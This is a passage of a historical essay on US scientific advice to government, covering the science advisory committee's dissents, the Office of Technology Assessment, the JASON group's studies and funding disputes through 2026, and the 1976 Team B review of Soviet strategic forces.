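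When senators asked which scientists outside the Pentagon had taken part in the review of the system, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky testified that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He thought deployment was unwise. Packard also supplied a list of experts that included the president's committee. Senators learned through further questions that officials had consulted the committee three days after Nixon announced his decision.

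Foster made a similar claim in 1970, when he told senators that a special panel had found that Safeguard would do the job the Defense Department wanted. Two of the panel's members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to deny that they had supported the department's case. The panel's report, which the Pentagon released that July, showed that the members thought the missiles could be defended more cost-effectively and disagreed about whether Safeguard could protect the population against a Chinese attack. The report did not wholly contradict Foster, since a system can be poor value and still work, but it was not the endorsement senators would have understood from his testimony.

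These are clear cases of legitimation, since most of the experts whose names officials used opposed the decision. A panel can also legitimize a decision willingly. Von Hippel and Primack describe a panel on cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that caused cancer in animals. In 1969 the health secretary, Robert Finch, banned them from food but allowed companies to keep selling them for diabetes and obesity. He then convened an advisory committee, which agreed that the medical benefits outweighed the possible harm. After a highly critical congressional investigation, the same committee met again and, with essentially no new evidence, found no acceptable proof that cyclamates worked for either condition.

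The public fight over Safeguard was closer than the one inside the government. In 1969 the Senate approved the first two sites only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie.

### To advise or to legitimise

Primack and von Hippel thought every adviser had to decide whether an official wanted advice or only wanted to use the adviser's name. *The Advisor's Dilemma* explains that advisers who stay may help an administration mislead the public, while those who leave deprive the government of their knowledge and may be replaced by someone more obedient.

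Silence was by far the most common choice for advisers in the controversies that Primack and von Hippel studied. It preserves access, which advisers tend to think they will need later for something more important. The two physicists suspected that people overestimate their future influence. An adviser compares a current fight, whose difficulties are obvious, with imagined successes that have not yet met any opposition.

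An adviser who resigns is no longer responsible for what the government does next, but if the adviser leaves quietly, the public learns nothing. Leaking a document can inform the public while protecting the source, but it may have little effect if no expert explains the document. The *New York Times* accurately reported in March 1969 that the officials viewed the supersonic airliner negatively, but the public took little interest until the documents themselves became public months later.

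Garwin testified from public information, which let him give Congress his judgement without breaking his promise of confidentiality. This approach works only when enough evidence is public. It also separates the two roles less cleanly than his comparison with a lawyer suggests, since people listened to him partly because they knew he had seen the programme from the inside.

Primack and von Hippel proposed that advisers should be obliged to tell the public about government policies that may threaten its health or welfare, and should also speak out when officials suppress or misrepresent information that a public debate needs. They answered the objection that this would encourage false alarms by saying that they knew of no adviser who had sought publicity over an unfounded concern. But few advisers spoke out at all under the existing rules, so we can learn little from their experience about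 what would happen if speaking out became normal.

### The case for confidential advice

The opposing argument is that a president who is still deciding has to be able to explore doubts, consider unpopular options and admit ignorance. The president will do this less openly with advisers who may later testify against the decision, and officials will start choosing advisers for loyalty. Advisers, unlike the president, are also unelected, so one who loses an argument in private has no obvious right to continue it in public.

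Professional norms supported this view. The Operations Research Society of America, a society for analysts of military and business decisions, told its members to follow a client's confidentiality rules scrupulously and to report results only to the sponsor unless they had permission to share them with others.

Primack and von Hippel called the comparison with a lawyer and client absurd. They argued that a lawyer helps one side against an opponent, and that the government should not treat Congress and the public as opponents. They also thought a president's election did not relieve advisers of their duties as citizens. Both replies are persuasive when officials misstate the advice, but they do not address the worry about candour, which arises even when nobody is deceiving anyone and which the appeals court took seriously in *Soucie v. David*.

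The history of missile defence partly supports the argument for keeping advice private, since advisers helped to block deployment for years without taking their case to the public. But once Johnson had decided, for political reasons, to deploy, private advice could neither change his decision nor stop McNamara from quoting it selectively.

The advisers who dissented in public did not immediately lose their access. Garwin had testified against the supersonic airliner and Drell against Safeguard in 1970. By Garwin's account, both signed a secret report on spy satellites to Edward David, the science adviser, in July 1971. Their panel wanted a new type that would radio pictures to the ground, instead of a rival system that it considered riskier. In late August the two men briefed Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and in September he approved the new satellite and cancelled its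 rival. David had disagreed with the panel but, in Garwin's words, "played fair".

### The end of the committee

The President's Science Advisory Committee outlasted the airliner project by less than two years. In January 1973, shortly after his re-election, Nixon sent Congress a reorganisation plan that abolished the Office of Science and Technology and gave its main functions to the director of the National Science Foundation. He ended the committee at about the same time. Garwin dates its end to February 1973 and thinks his report on the airliner may have contributed.

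Garwin's explanation is plausible, since committee members had embarrassed Nixon over two of his favoured projects. But if Nixon was retaliating, he waited almost four years after the report to end the committee, and the White House kept using advice from Garwin, the best-known dissenter, in the meantime.

The administration presented the plan as a way to simplify the president's office. The plan also abolished a space policy council and an emergency planning office, which suggests that science was not the only target. But a general wish to cut offices does not explain why Nixon gave up a part-time committee that cost little and could have continued without a large staff.

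The committee had also become less useful to presidents than it had been after Sputnik. By the late 1960s the United States was clearly ahead in space and strategic weapons, and the Pentagon had its own experts. Johnson had already overruled the scientists on missile defence. This decline probably made the committee easy to abolish, and its members' dissent gave Nixon a reason not to save it. The evidence does not show that he would have kept a more loyal committee.

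Whatever his motive, Nixon could end the committee because, unlike the reactor safety committee, it had no basis in law. In 1976 Congress created a new White House science office by statute.

### Congress's own advisers

Congress had meanwhile set up its own source of technical advice. During the airliner debate, its members had relied on the administration for much of their information and on volunteers such as Shurcliff to challenge it. In October 1972 Congress passed an act creating the Office of Technology Assessment, which began work in 1974. Six senators and six representatives governed the office, with equal numbers from each party, so the president could not choose its questions or suppress its reports.

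In April 1978 a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether the possible benefits of a second generation of supersonic airliners justified more federal spending on research. Anyone could buy the office's report, *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), from the Government Printing Office. Nixon had asked Garwin's panel a similar question and kept the answer from Congress for more than two years.

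The office was independent of the president, but Congress withdrew its funding, and it closed in September 1995. Republicans had won control of both houses in the 1994 elections after promising to reduce spending, including on Congress itself. Critics considered the office's studies too slow and thought other organisations could do the work. Supporters replied that few others combined technical expertise with a governing board that both parties shared.

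## JASON, the physicists who advise the Pentagon

JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon and other federal agencies, began work in 1960. It has outlasted the President's Science Advisory Committee and the Office of Technology Assessment, although it has twice lost its main sponsor. Its members choose new members and can propose their own topics, so they have more freedom than most government advisers. But the agencies that pay for their studies largely control who may read them.

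### How the group protects its independence

JASON grew out of a plan to earn more money. After Sputnik, many physicists more than doubled their salaries by consulting for the Pentagon in the summer, but the defence contractors who arranged the work made twice as much from it. Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* describes how a few physicists at Berkeley decided to form their own company. Charles Townes, a Columbia physicist then working for the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, persuaded them to join the institute instead. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, approved $250,000 in funding. The founders listed the physicists they most wanted to work with, all friends or colleagues, and about 80 percent of those invited joined. A founder's wife suggested the name, after the leader of the Argonauts in Greek myth.

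Some of the scientists had made radical political statements that opponents could use to discredit their work. Townes therefore proposed adding a group of senior advisers, about three quarters of them well-known hawks, including Edward Teller.

The founders wanted officials to describe their problems and concerns and then let the members decide what to investigate, according to *Keith Brueckner (1924–2014)*, a memoir of one of the founders (Bialek, 2023). In the early years, the members heard classified briefings in Washington each spring, picked their topics and worked on them together for six weeks in the summer. They have since lost some of this freedom. By 2002 several agencies were posing problems for them, and Congress now orders some of their studies by law.

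*Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002) reported that a new JASON member needed significant research achievements, a tenured post at a research university and the willingness to give up much of every summer. Tenure makes it easier for members to be frank, because they keep their university jobs even if they annoy the Pentagon. At 65, members become senior advisers and are less active.

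The members have also invented ways to tell incoming missiles from decoys and to communicate with submarines by radio. A laser they developed helps the Air Force take sharper photographs of passing satellites, according to WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. Useful inventions probably gave agencies a reason to keep hiring a group whose conclusions they sometimes disliked.

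An outside contractor handles JASON's money, travel and security, so members do not work directly for the agencies they advise. The Institute for Defense Analyses was the first contractor, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation took over later. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) lists the contractor's duties, which include running a secure facility and managing clearances for some of the government's most closely guarded programmes. But the government can still withdraw members' clearances, as it did with Oppenheimer's.

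The science writer Ann Finkbeiner, who has studied JASON closely, called its members the world's "most independent defence science advisers" in *JASON past, present, and future* (2011). This fits how they choose colleagues and topics, but they have much less control over publication. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes closed meetings, an unpublicised membership and mostly classified reports, which make the group's effect hard to assess.

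An agency can withhold a JASON report even if it is unclassified. The Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 JASON study of crop production, according to FAS's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. The department's lawyers relied on the protection for internal advice that the court discussed in *Soucie v. David*.

### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, four members took up a question nobody in the government had asked them. At a summer session, probably in 1966, some members heard a rumour that someone in the Pentagon or the White House wanted to use tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in Vietnam or Laos. According to Palladium, a retired head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had suggested to the physicist Freeman Dyson at a JASON party that using the occasional nuclear weapon would keep the enemy uncertain.

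Steven Weinberg, who later won a Nobel Prize, wanted nothing to do with the war. But he recalled in *What is JASON?* that the rumour appalled him and some of his colleagues, so they decided to analyse the idea. He wrote the study with Dyson and two scientists from the University of Chicago.

They deliberately left out ethics. Weinberg thought that raising moral objections would make readers doubt that the analysis was impartial, and that officials would consider themselves just as capable of judging the ethics. The hydrogen bomb advisers of 1949, by contrast, had included moral objections in their report.

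Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, assumed that American forces would attack only military targets in the combat zone and would avoid civilian casualties where practicable. They then went through the possible targets:

| Target | What the authors concluded |
|---|---|
| Troops | Vulnerable only in large, concentrated formations, while the enemy usually moved in small groups under forest cover |
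| Viet Cong base areas | Vulnerable, but two of the areas covered about 1,000 square miles each, and someone would have to locate the targets inside them first |
| Airfields | Ideal targets, including the ten still working in North Vietnam |
| Bridges | Good targets, but an accurate conventional missile might do almost as well |
| Forest trails | Fallen trees could block them, but the enemy could reopen many of them in a month or two |

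The main difficulty was finding the enemy. In one American exercise, a two-seat aircraft flew eight sorties over targets that included an infantry company, a tank company and a missile site, and its crew spotted none of them. War games had made nuclear weapons look more useful than they would be, because the players committed large forces to intense battles within a few days. The report predicted that a longer game would end in stalemate, with the enemy retreating into the forest.

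They admitted that some of their figures were weak. They guessed, for example, that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day through fallen forest. At that rate, 50,000 men could clear roughly 2,800 miles in 30 days. Bombing the same trails again would achieve little, because "a tree can only be blown down once". They also estimated that replacing the existing bombing of North Vietnam's supply lines with nuclear attacks would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

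The second half of the study considered what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave nuclear weapons to the other side. American forces were concentrated in 14 bases, which contained about 70 target areas, each about two miles across and packed with soldiers, equipment or supplies. A coordinated strike with about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons, fired from outside the bases, would essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. The study considered it more likely that the other side could deliver only a few weapons at a time, but even that would cause extremely high casualties.

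They concluded that nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage if it alone used them, and would do it serious military harm if the enemy could retaliate. They did not discuss ethics, but they warned that the political effects "would be uniformly bad and could be catastrophic" (quoted in Kucia, *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*). The study took only three months of their combined working time, and they asked professional experts to investigate further.

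Weinberg later said the analysis was honest but had come out much as he expected. If he had expected a different answer, he would not have helped write the report, for ethical reasons that it left out. An official who disagreed with the report could check its stated assumptions and calculations, but could not tell that its authors had started out hoping to discourage the use of nuclear weapons, or that they would have dropped the project if they had expected the opposite result.

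Weinberg never learned whether the report had any effect, or whether anyone had seriously considered using nuclear weapons in the war. There is reason to doubt that it changed the outcome, since the report itself says that military experts and the public already widely agreed that using the weapons would not be worth the political damage. The report supported this intuition with detailed analysis, which might have mattered if someone had formally proposed a nuclear attack.

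### The sensor barrier

JASON's several studies of the bombing campaign had a more visible effect. President Johnson began the sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965, hoping to destroy its supply lines and frighten its leaders into negotiating. JASON concluded that the bombing was futile, because the North Vietnamese repaired the damage as fast as the Americans caused it. Nearly 100,000 people worked full-time on repairs. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara came to agree and began looking for another way to stop soldiers and supplies from moving south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths.

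McNamara first considered a physical barrier. JASON members studied historical barriers, prisoner interviews and French colonial documents, and decided that it would not work. Richard Garwin, who was then a new member, listed more than 30 ways to defeat it. The scientists proposed an electronic barrier instead:

1. Aircraft would drop small noisemakers on the trails and listening devices in the trees above them.
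2. When someone set off a noisemaker, a listening device would detect the sound and send a signal to an aircraft circling overhead.
3. The aircraft would relay the signal to a central computer, whose operators would judge whether enemy forces had caused it.
4. If so, the operators would call in an airstrike.

The system could cost up to $1 billion. McNamara flew by helicopter to meet the scientists at a house on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and approved it despite objections from sceptical and even hostile military leaders. He moved faster than the scientists wanted, because they thought the design needed more study. The sensors proved unreliable, and the Air Force resisted letting computer operators tell it what to bomb.

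Accounts differ on which JASON group was responsible for the idea. Palladium credits members who spent the summer in Santa Barbara, California. But a second group of scientists, mostly from the Boston area, also worked on the barrier that summer under JASON's name, and many of them were not regular members. The distinction mattered later, when critics blamed all of JASON for the system.

McNamara's decision is good evidence that JASON had influence. He replaced the physical barrier he had been considering with the scientists' electronic one, although his own officers objected. He also copied lines from a JASON report into a memo telling Johnson that the bombing was failing. But the scientists had designed the barrier as an alternative to bombing, and Johnson kept bombing. McNamara resigned in November 1967 after failing again to stop the bombing, which continued for another year. In total,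 the United States dropped 864,000 tons of bombs on North Vietnam. JASON had persuaded McNamara but not the president, and it had no say in whether the government would use the barrier to replace the bombing or add to it.

The sensors worked better in a battle that JASON had not planned for. In January 1968, about 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded 5,000 Marines at Khe Sanh, a base near the border with Laos. The Marines used sensor data to predict where the enemy would gather and directed artillery and airstrikes there. A Marine officer later told Congress that American casualties would have been twice as high without the sensors.

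Science for the People, an organisation of activist scientists who opposed the war, argued in 1972 that the Pentagon had turned the barrier into an "automated battlefield", which let it keep devastating Indochina while fewer Americans died. On this view, the JASON scientists had made the war easier to continue by reducing political opposition at home. The argument is plausible, but other policies, including the withdrawal of American ground troops, were also reducing American casualties by then.

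The Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the war that the press published in 1971, revealed JASON's part in the barrier. Protesters then confronted the group's members in public. In June 1972, young French scientists chased the physicist Murray Gell-Mann out of the Collège de France in Paris after he refused to discuss his work for the Pentagon. At a conference in Trieste, Italy, that September, about 300 people denounced five members as war criminals. When the organisers moved the meeting to a suburb, 100 riot police kept protesters away. Someone set fire to one member's garage, and 49 faculty members at Columbia University signed a petition telling members to leave either JASON or the university.

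Weinberg was one of the five scientists at Trieste. He had avoided work on the war except for the study arguing against nuclear weapons. The study's title and authors' names had leaked soon after he wrote it, which made JASON's role look more sinister than he thought it was. He could not defend himself by describing the contents, because the government kept them classified until 2003.

Many members quietly left, and the group became less productive. The university jobs that protected members from the Pentagon also exposed them to colleagues and students who opposed their work.

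### The 1995 study of small nuclear tests

Most of JASON's work after Vietnam attracted little attention, but in 1995 it took part in a public argument about nuclear testing. President Clinton had made a comprehensive test ban one of his administration's highest priorities, but the government still had to decide whether the treaty should allow very small explosions. Some senators wanted to fund hydronuclear tests, which release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy, to help check that existing weapons remained safe and reliable.

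Sidney Drell, who had contradicted the Pentagon's claims about the Safeguard missile defence system in 1970, chaired the study. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) examined each type of weapon that the United States planned to keep and assessed whether underground tests of various sizes would add significantly to what the country needed to know about them. It concluded that the United States could maintain the weapons without low-yield tests.

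The summary came out partly by accident. It was unclassified, but the Department of Energy controlled it and had not formally cleared it for release. According to an account on the FAS website by Garwin, one of the 14 authors, a senator read an excerpt aloud on August 4 to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests. Garwin thought the senator had taken the passage out of context. The department then gave the full summary to Senator James Exon, which made it public. Garwin had waited more than two years for the release of his report on the supersonic airliner, but the public could read this one the day after it was finished.

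A week later, on August 11, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "zero" yield treaty, which would ban every nuclear explosion, however small. He recalled in the statement that Eisenhower and Kennedy had also wanted a comprehensive ban (White House, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1995).

The timing and the close match between the question JASON studied and Clinton's decision suggest that JASON had some influence. If small tests had been necessary to keep the weapons reliable, a zero limit would have been much harder to defend. But Clinton already wanted a strong treaty. France also backed a zero limit that month, and a complete ban fitted the nuclear powers' promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to work towards disarmament. JASON probably helped Clinton reject an exception for small tests, but it did not give him the goal of a test ban. Eisenhower's advisers played a similar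 part in 1958, when they supplied technical arguments for a policy he was already inclined to support.

Opponents of the decision also cited the study. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued that other countries could secretly carry out very small tests, and pointed out that even JASON thought monitoring them would require cooperation and equipment on site. This does not contradict JASON's main finding, because the United States could do without small tests and still be unable to tell whether another country was carrying them out.

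The public argument also began before the study was complete. In a speech the following month, printed in the Congressional Record, a senator who favoured testing was still waiting for JASON to finish and publish the full report. Congress could therefore read JASON's conclusions, but not all of its reasoning, before Clinton's announcement. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

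Puzzanghera also reports that JASON members questioned in 1997 whether the government would finish mapping the human genome by its 2005 deadline, and that the project then sped up greatly. But a private company began competing with the project in 1998, which could explain the faster pace just as well.

### The dispute over new members in 2002

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the Pentagon that pays for high-risk research, was JASON's main sponsor for its first four decades. By 2002 the Pentagon provided $1.5 million a year, and the Department of Energy and other agencies another $2.25 million, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated*.

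In late 2001 DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. Members refused because they decided the candidates did not meet their standards, and DARPA cancelled JASON's contract. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reports that DARPA complained the group had too many physicists and had failed to adapt after the Cold War, and that several members thought the agency wanted some control over what they studied.

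Members had evidence against the complaint. Nearly 40 percent of them had doctorates in other fields, and they had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. But neither fact shows that they had enough expertise in information technology, DARPA's main interest. A group that picks its own members can protect itself from a sponsor and still keep choosing people with similar backgrounds. In 2002 only about 10 percent of the members were women, partly because JASON had started as an all-male group of mostly physicists.

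Political motives may also have played a part. Some of JASON's findings conflicted with the Bush administration's views on missile defence and on the possible need to resume nuclear testing. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, declined to comment on the dispute, and nobody has produced a document showing that these findings caused the break.

Supporters thought JASON's right to choose its own members was essential. AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) prints a letter in which Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey argued that this right kept members from feeling obliged to the Pentagon. John Marburger, the director of the White House science office, also praised the group publicly, so the administration was not united against it.

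The Pentagon office that supervised DARPA rescued JASON on May 10, 2002, by signing a contract worth $3.3 million through the end of the year, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). JASON kept control of its membership. Steven Koonin, who chaired its steering committee, said about half of the studies it had to do at the time were classified.

JASON was in an unusually strong position for an advisory panel. It could refuse its main sponsor's demand because other agencies wanted its work and its members did not depend on the pay. Even so, the dispute delayed several studies, including some on counterterrorism, and the group could not have continued for long without a new sponsor.

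### The contract that lapsed in 2019

The second break did not involve a public dispute over membership. MITRE managed JASON under a five-year contract that let any federal agency commission a study by adding an order. JASON had many clients as a result, but all of their studies depended on that one Pentagon contract.

In November 2018 the Pentagon began choosing a contractor for the next five years. It cancelled the competition on March 28, 2019, three days before the old contract expired. It offered to pay for a single study but not for a contract that other agencies could use. An official who explained the arrangement to FAS did not know why.

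The Pentagon said publicly that its needs had changed and it now required only one study. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) quotes a spokesperson who said the decision made "the most economic sense". This might have been true for the research office that held the contract, but that office did not pay for all the studies that would stop. The Navy had also recently closed its own research advisory committee, which made some observers suspect a wider effort to limit independent advice.

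Some former officials doubted that JASON was a great loss. Loren DeJonge Schulman, who had worked at the Pentagon, wanted to know who had given the group its tasks and whether its work was useful to policymakers. A former intelligence official had come across one JASON study in more than a decade, and thought its findings "didn't really represent reality". One bad study is weak evidence about the others, but Schulman's questions are hard to answer when most of the reports are secret.

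The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear warheads, stepped in because JASON was already working on studies for it. On April 25 it offered JASON an eight-month contract starting in June, according to Physics World. Members of Congress from both parties also objected to the Pentagon's decision. *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019) quotes their warning that losing the group could deprive security agencies of "sober and sound advice".

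In December 2019 Congress made the rescue more lasting by directing the Pentagon to reach a new arrangement with JASON, according to FAS (2019). It would be similar to the earlier contracts but probably under the Pentagon's acquisition office instead of its research office. FAS also reported that the Pentagon still requested no money for the group in the following budget, so the House added $3 million for overhead. Neither the NNSA nor Congress had to agree with JASON's past advice to save the group. The NNSA wanted its studies finished, and Congress wanted technical judgement from outside the agencies it oversees.

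### JASON in 2026 and the plutonium study

JASON now has about 70 members. MITRE's contract to manage the group was due to end on August 27, 2026, and in May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to manage it after that. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* shows that the Pentagon planned to consider only university research centres and federally funded ones, because it wanted unbiased research. The process was more orderly than in 2019, but JASON still depended on the Pentagon to renew its support.

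The group has published at least two studies of AI, both in 2017, one on AI research relevant to the Pentagon and the other on AI in health care. They came before the large language models behind today's frontier systems. Members may have studied those systems for the government since then, but the public would not necessarily know.

JASON's best-known recent study concerns plutonium. A nuclear weapon has a plutonium core, called a pit, that radioactive decay slowly damages. The NNSA wants to make at least 80 new pits a year, in New Mexico and South Carolina, and has justified this partly by the age of the existing ones. The South Carolina plant alone might cost $25 billion, a figure the agency calls a placeholder.

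JASON's earlier advice had helped both sides of this argument. In 2006 it concluded that most plutonium pits would last at least 100 years. In 2019 it urged the country, in a two-page assessment, to re-establish pit production "expeditiously", and the NNSA used the assessment to support its plans. The agency had rescued JASON that same year, but there is no direct evidence that JASON's members were returning a favour, and their next major study was less helpful to the agency.

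Congress ordered that study, and JASON finished it in March 2026. *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reported that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on how weapons currently perform. Scientists had begun to see some effects of ageing after 2010, but the metal partly repairs radiation damage itself. The report also recommended establishing the ability to make pits in case problems appeared later.

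The NNSA initially withheld these findings. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the pit programme, requested the unclassified summary, the agency blacked out all the text. It had released the summaries of two earlier studies (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*, 2026). The agency released the new summary on August 7, about three weeks after the group publicised the redaction, but kept the full report secret (Liang, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, 2026).

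The Union of Concerned Scientists then argued in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that the JASON study cast doubt on the urgent need for new pits. That is a reasonable reading of the findings about present performance. But JASON did not rule out future problems, and it supported having a production capability, which the NNSA can cite in its favor. The study therefore weakens the case for building a plant quickly more than the case for building one at all.

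It is too early to tell whether the advice will change the programme. Members of Congress can now use the summary when they question the agency's budget, but without the full report they cannot check how JASON reached its conclusions. PolicyRisk describes a law requiring the NNSA to seek another JASON assessment by 2030.

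## Team B, the 1976 outside review of Soviet strength

JASON elects its own members partly so that sponsors cannot fill it with people who agree with them. In 1976 the sponsors of Team B, another secret panel, chose its members for their opinions, as the panel admitted in its report. The members had access to the intelligence behind the Central Intelligence Agency's estimates of Soviet nuclear strength, and they concluded that the agency had seriously underestimated the danger.

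### The request for a rival review

Each year the American intelligence agencies produced a joint National Intelligence Estimate of the Soviet forces that could attack the United States. The CIA drafted most of it, and the other agencies could record dissents.

The estimates had been badly wrong in the 1960s, as Raymond Garthoff shows in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of the CIA's own history. In 1964, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the Air Force, usually the most pessimistic agency, had predicted no more than 900. Analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would stop building once it had enough missiles to deter an attack.

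The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent citizens, thought the agencies were still underestimating Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis" of the same evidence. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted, and the other intelligence chiefs all supported him. According to Wikipedia's *Team B*, he doubted that a temporary outside group could do a more thorough job than the agencies, and suggested that the board first examine the estimate then being prepared.

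The board did so and found weaknesses. Colby (1975) complained that the board's comments might leave Ford with "a very erroneous impression" of the agencies' work. Three board members investigated further, including Edward Teller, who had promoted the hydrogen bomb, and John Foster, who had defended the Safeguard missile defence system. In April 1976 the board repeated its request, and George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed.

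### How the members were chosen

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reports that board members took an active part in choosing the outsiders. One of the three teams studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another studied defences against low-flying bombers. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

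Pipes had nine colleagues, including the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt and the former defence official Paul Nitze. Two of the nine still worked for the government: Jasper Welch, an Air Force general, and Paul Wolfowitz, from the arms control agency. In the introduction to its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team explained that the organisers had deliberately selected experts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". The federal rule that advisory panels must be balanced does not apply to CIA panels.

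The team's task was also one-sided. It was asked to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates suggested, but not whether a case could be made that they were less so.

### Twelve weeks with the evidence

Team B had as much access as almost any panel in this history. The CIA gave it a library of documents, let members request more and arranged interviews with government staff. Briefers included Sherman Kent, who had long run the CIA's estimates, and George Keegan, the Air Force intelligence chief and one of the fiercest critics of those estimates. But the members had only 12 weeks, and most offered between one and three days a week. They later acknowledged that this was too little time and that the report had flaws as a result.

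The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), a set of minutes, shows that on August 18 Team B agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". Its members also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the idea that Soviet military policy was fundamentally defensive. The CIA did not expect to have the team's document library ready until August 23. Some members had held senior government posts and probably knew the earlier estimates, but the team settled on its main criticism before its members began reviewing the evidence together.

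The official analysts and the outsiders worked separately and then met for three formal debates. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to argue with Pipes's prominent and articulate colleagues, which the Senate committee considered a needless mistake. The committee found that the debates produced a useful exchange of views on technical questions but little on Soviet objectives.

### Team B's case against the CIA

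Team B's central criticism was that American analysts were "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Many American officials believed that nuclear war would be mutual suicide, and that nuclear weapons were therefore useful only to deter an attack. Team B argued that analysts had projected this belief onto Moscow because they relied on satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which show what weapons a country has but not why it built them. It said they had neglected "soft" evidence, such as Soviet military writings and history.

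The team also objected that the estimates assessed each weapons programme separately and so missed their combined effect. It suspected that some analysts played down the Soviet build-up because of its implications for arms control talks.

In Team B's own interpretation, the Soviet Union wanted worldwide dominance and was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war if one came. Team B warned of a threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983. It also said Soviet leaders might expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

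### How the forecasts turned out

Team B's claims about intentions are hard to test, but it also made claims about weapons and spending that historians can compare with later evidence. Garthoff supplies most of the later figures:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | CIA | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 by early 1984, and a threat to the United States | Mainly for targets in Europe and Asia | 235 by 1984, deployed for targets in Europe and Asia |
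| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile | Production would continue, and the Soviets could convert shorter-range SS-20s | The programme would stay small | No SS-16s deployed and no SS-20s converted |
| Military spending | The needs of civilians would not restrain it | Growth of 4 to 5 percent a year from 1976 | Growth of about 2 percent a year, with almost none in weapons purchases |
| Civil defence | Could eventually keep losses in a nuclear war to an acceptable level | Soviet leaders probably not very optimistic about it | A 1980 estimate of 15 million immediate deaths even with full sheltering and evacuation |

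The CIA did better on the bomber and the mobile missile, but it also overestimated the growth in spending. Every year from 1974 to 1986, the official estimate exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. In 1972, the agencies had expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but it did not enter service until 1988.

Team B was therefore trying to correct the low forecasts of the 1960s when the agencies' forecasts had already begun to run too high. A participant whose name the CIA has withheld had raised this possibility at a joint meeting of the three teams in September 1976, arguing that periods of underestimation and overestimation alternated. Team B's report instead describes a consistent tendency to underestimate.

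Team B acknowledged that the Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft, that the bomber's crews rarely practised refuelling, and that their flights were fairly short, all of which suggested targets closer to home. But the team pointed out that the bomber could refuel in flight, and treated its capabilities as a guide to what the Soviet Union might intend.

### The submarine detector that nobody had found

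Missile submarines would have been the hardest part of the American nuclear force for the Soviet Union to destroy. According to the official 1975 estimate, the Soviet Union had little chance of learning to find them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B disagreed because Soviet scientists were putting great effort into detecting submarines without sound, for example from magnetic disturbances or wakes.

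Nobody had seen a working Soviet detection system. Team B found this "difficult to understand" after so much Soviet spending, and suggested that some detectors might already have been deployed without American intelligence noticing.

Heavy spending was a good reason to take the danger seriously, but finding no system should have made the team less worried. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system exists, and that the Soviet Union would have an even chance of hiding it. If a search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 11 percent. If the Soviet Union were better at hiding systems, the probability would fall by less, but finding nothing could never make it rise.

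Team B had a stronger case when it argued that the probability was not zero, though the feared breakthrough never came. It recommended a full review by experts of "indisputable neutrality", a standard the organisers had not applied to Team B itself.

A panel whose members all take a dark view of an adversary can still correct some of its own mistakes. Team B's members, for example, did not always accept concealment as an explanation. On September 8 they discussed whether Soviet missiles could fly a lower path that would give less warning of an attack. When Wolfowitz said that the Soviets tended to hide important capabilities, Welch replied that they had little to gain from hiding this one. Graham added that American intelligence could reasonably expect to detect any tests.

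### The leaks and the official estimate

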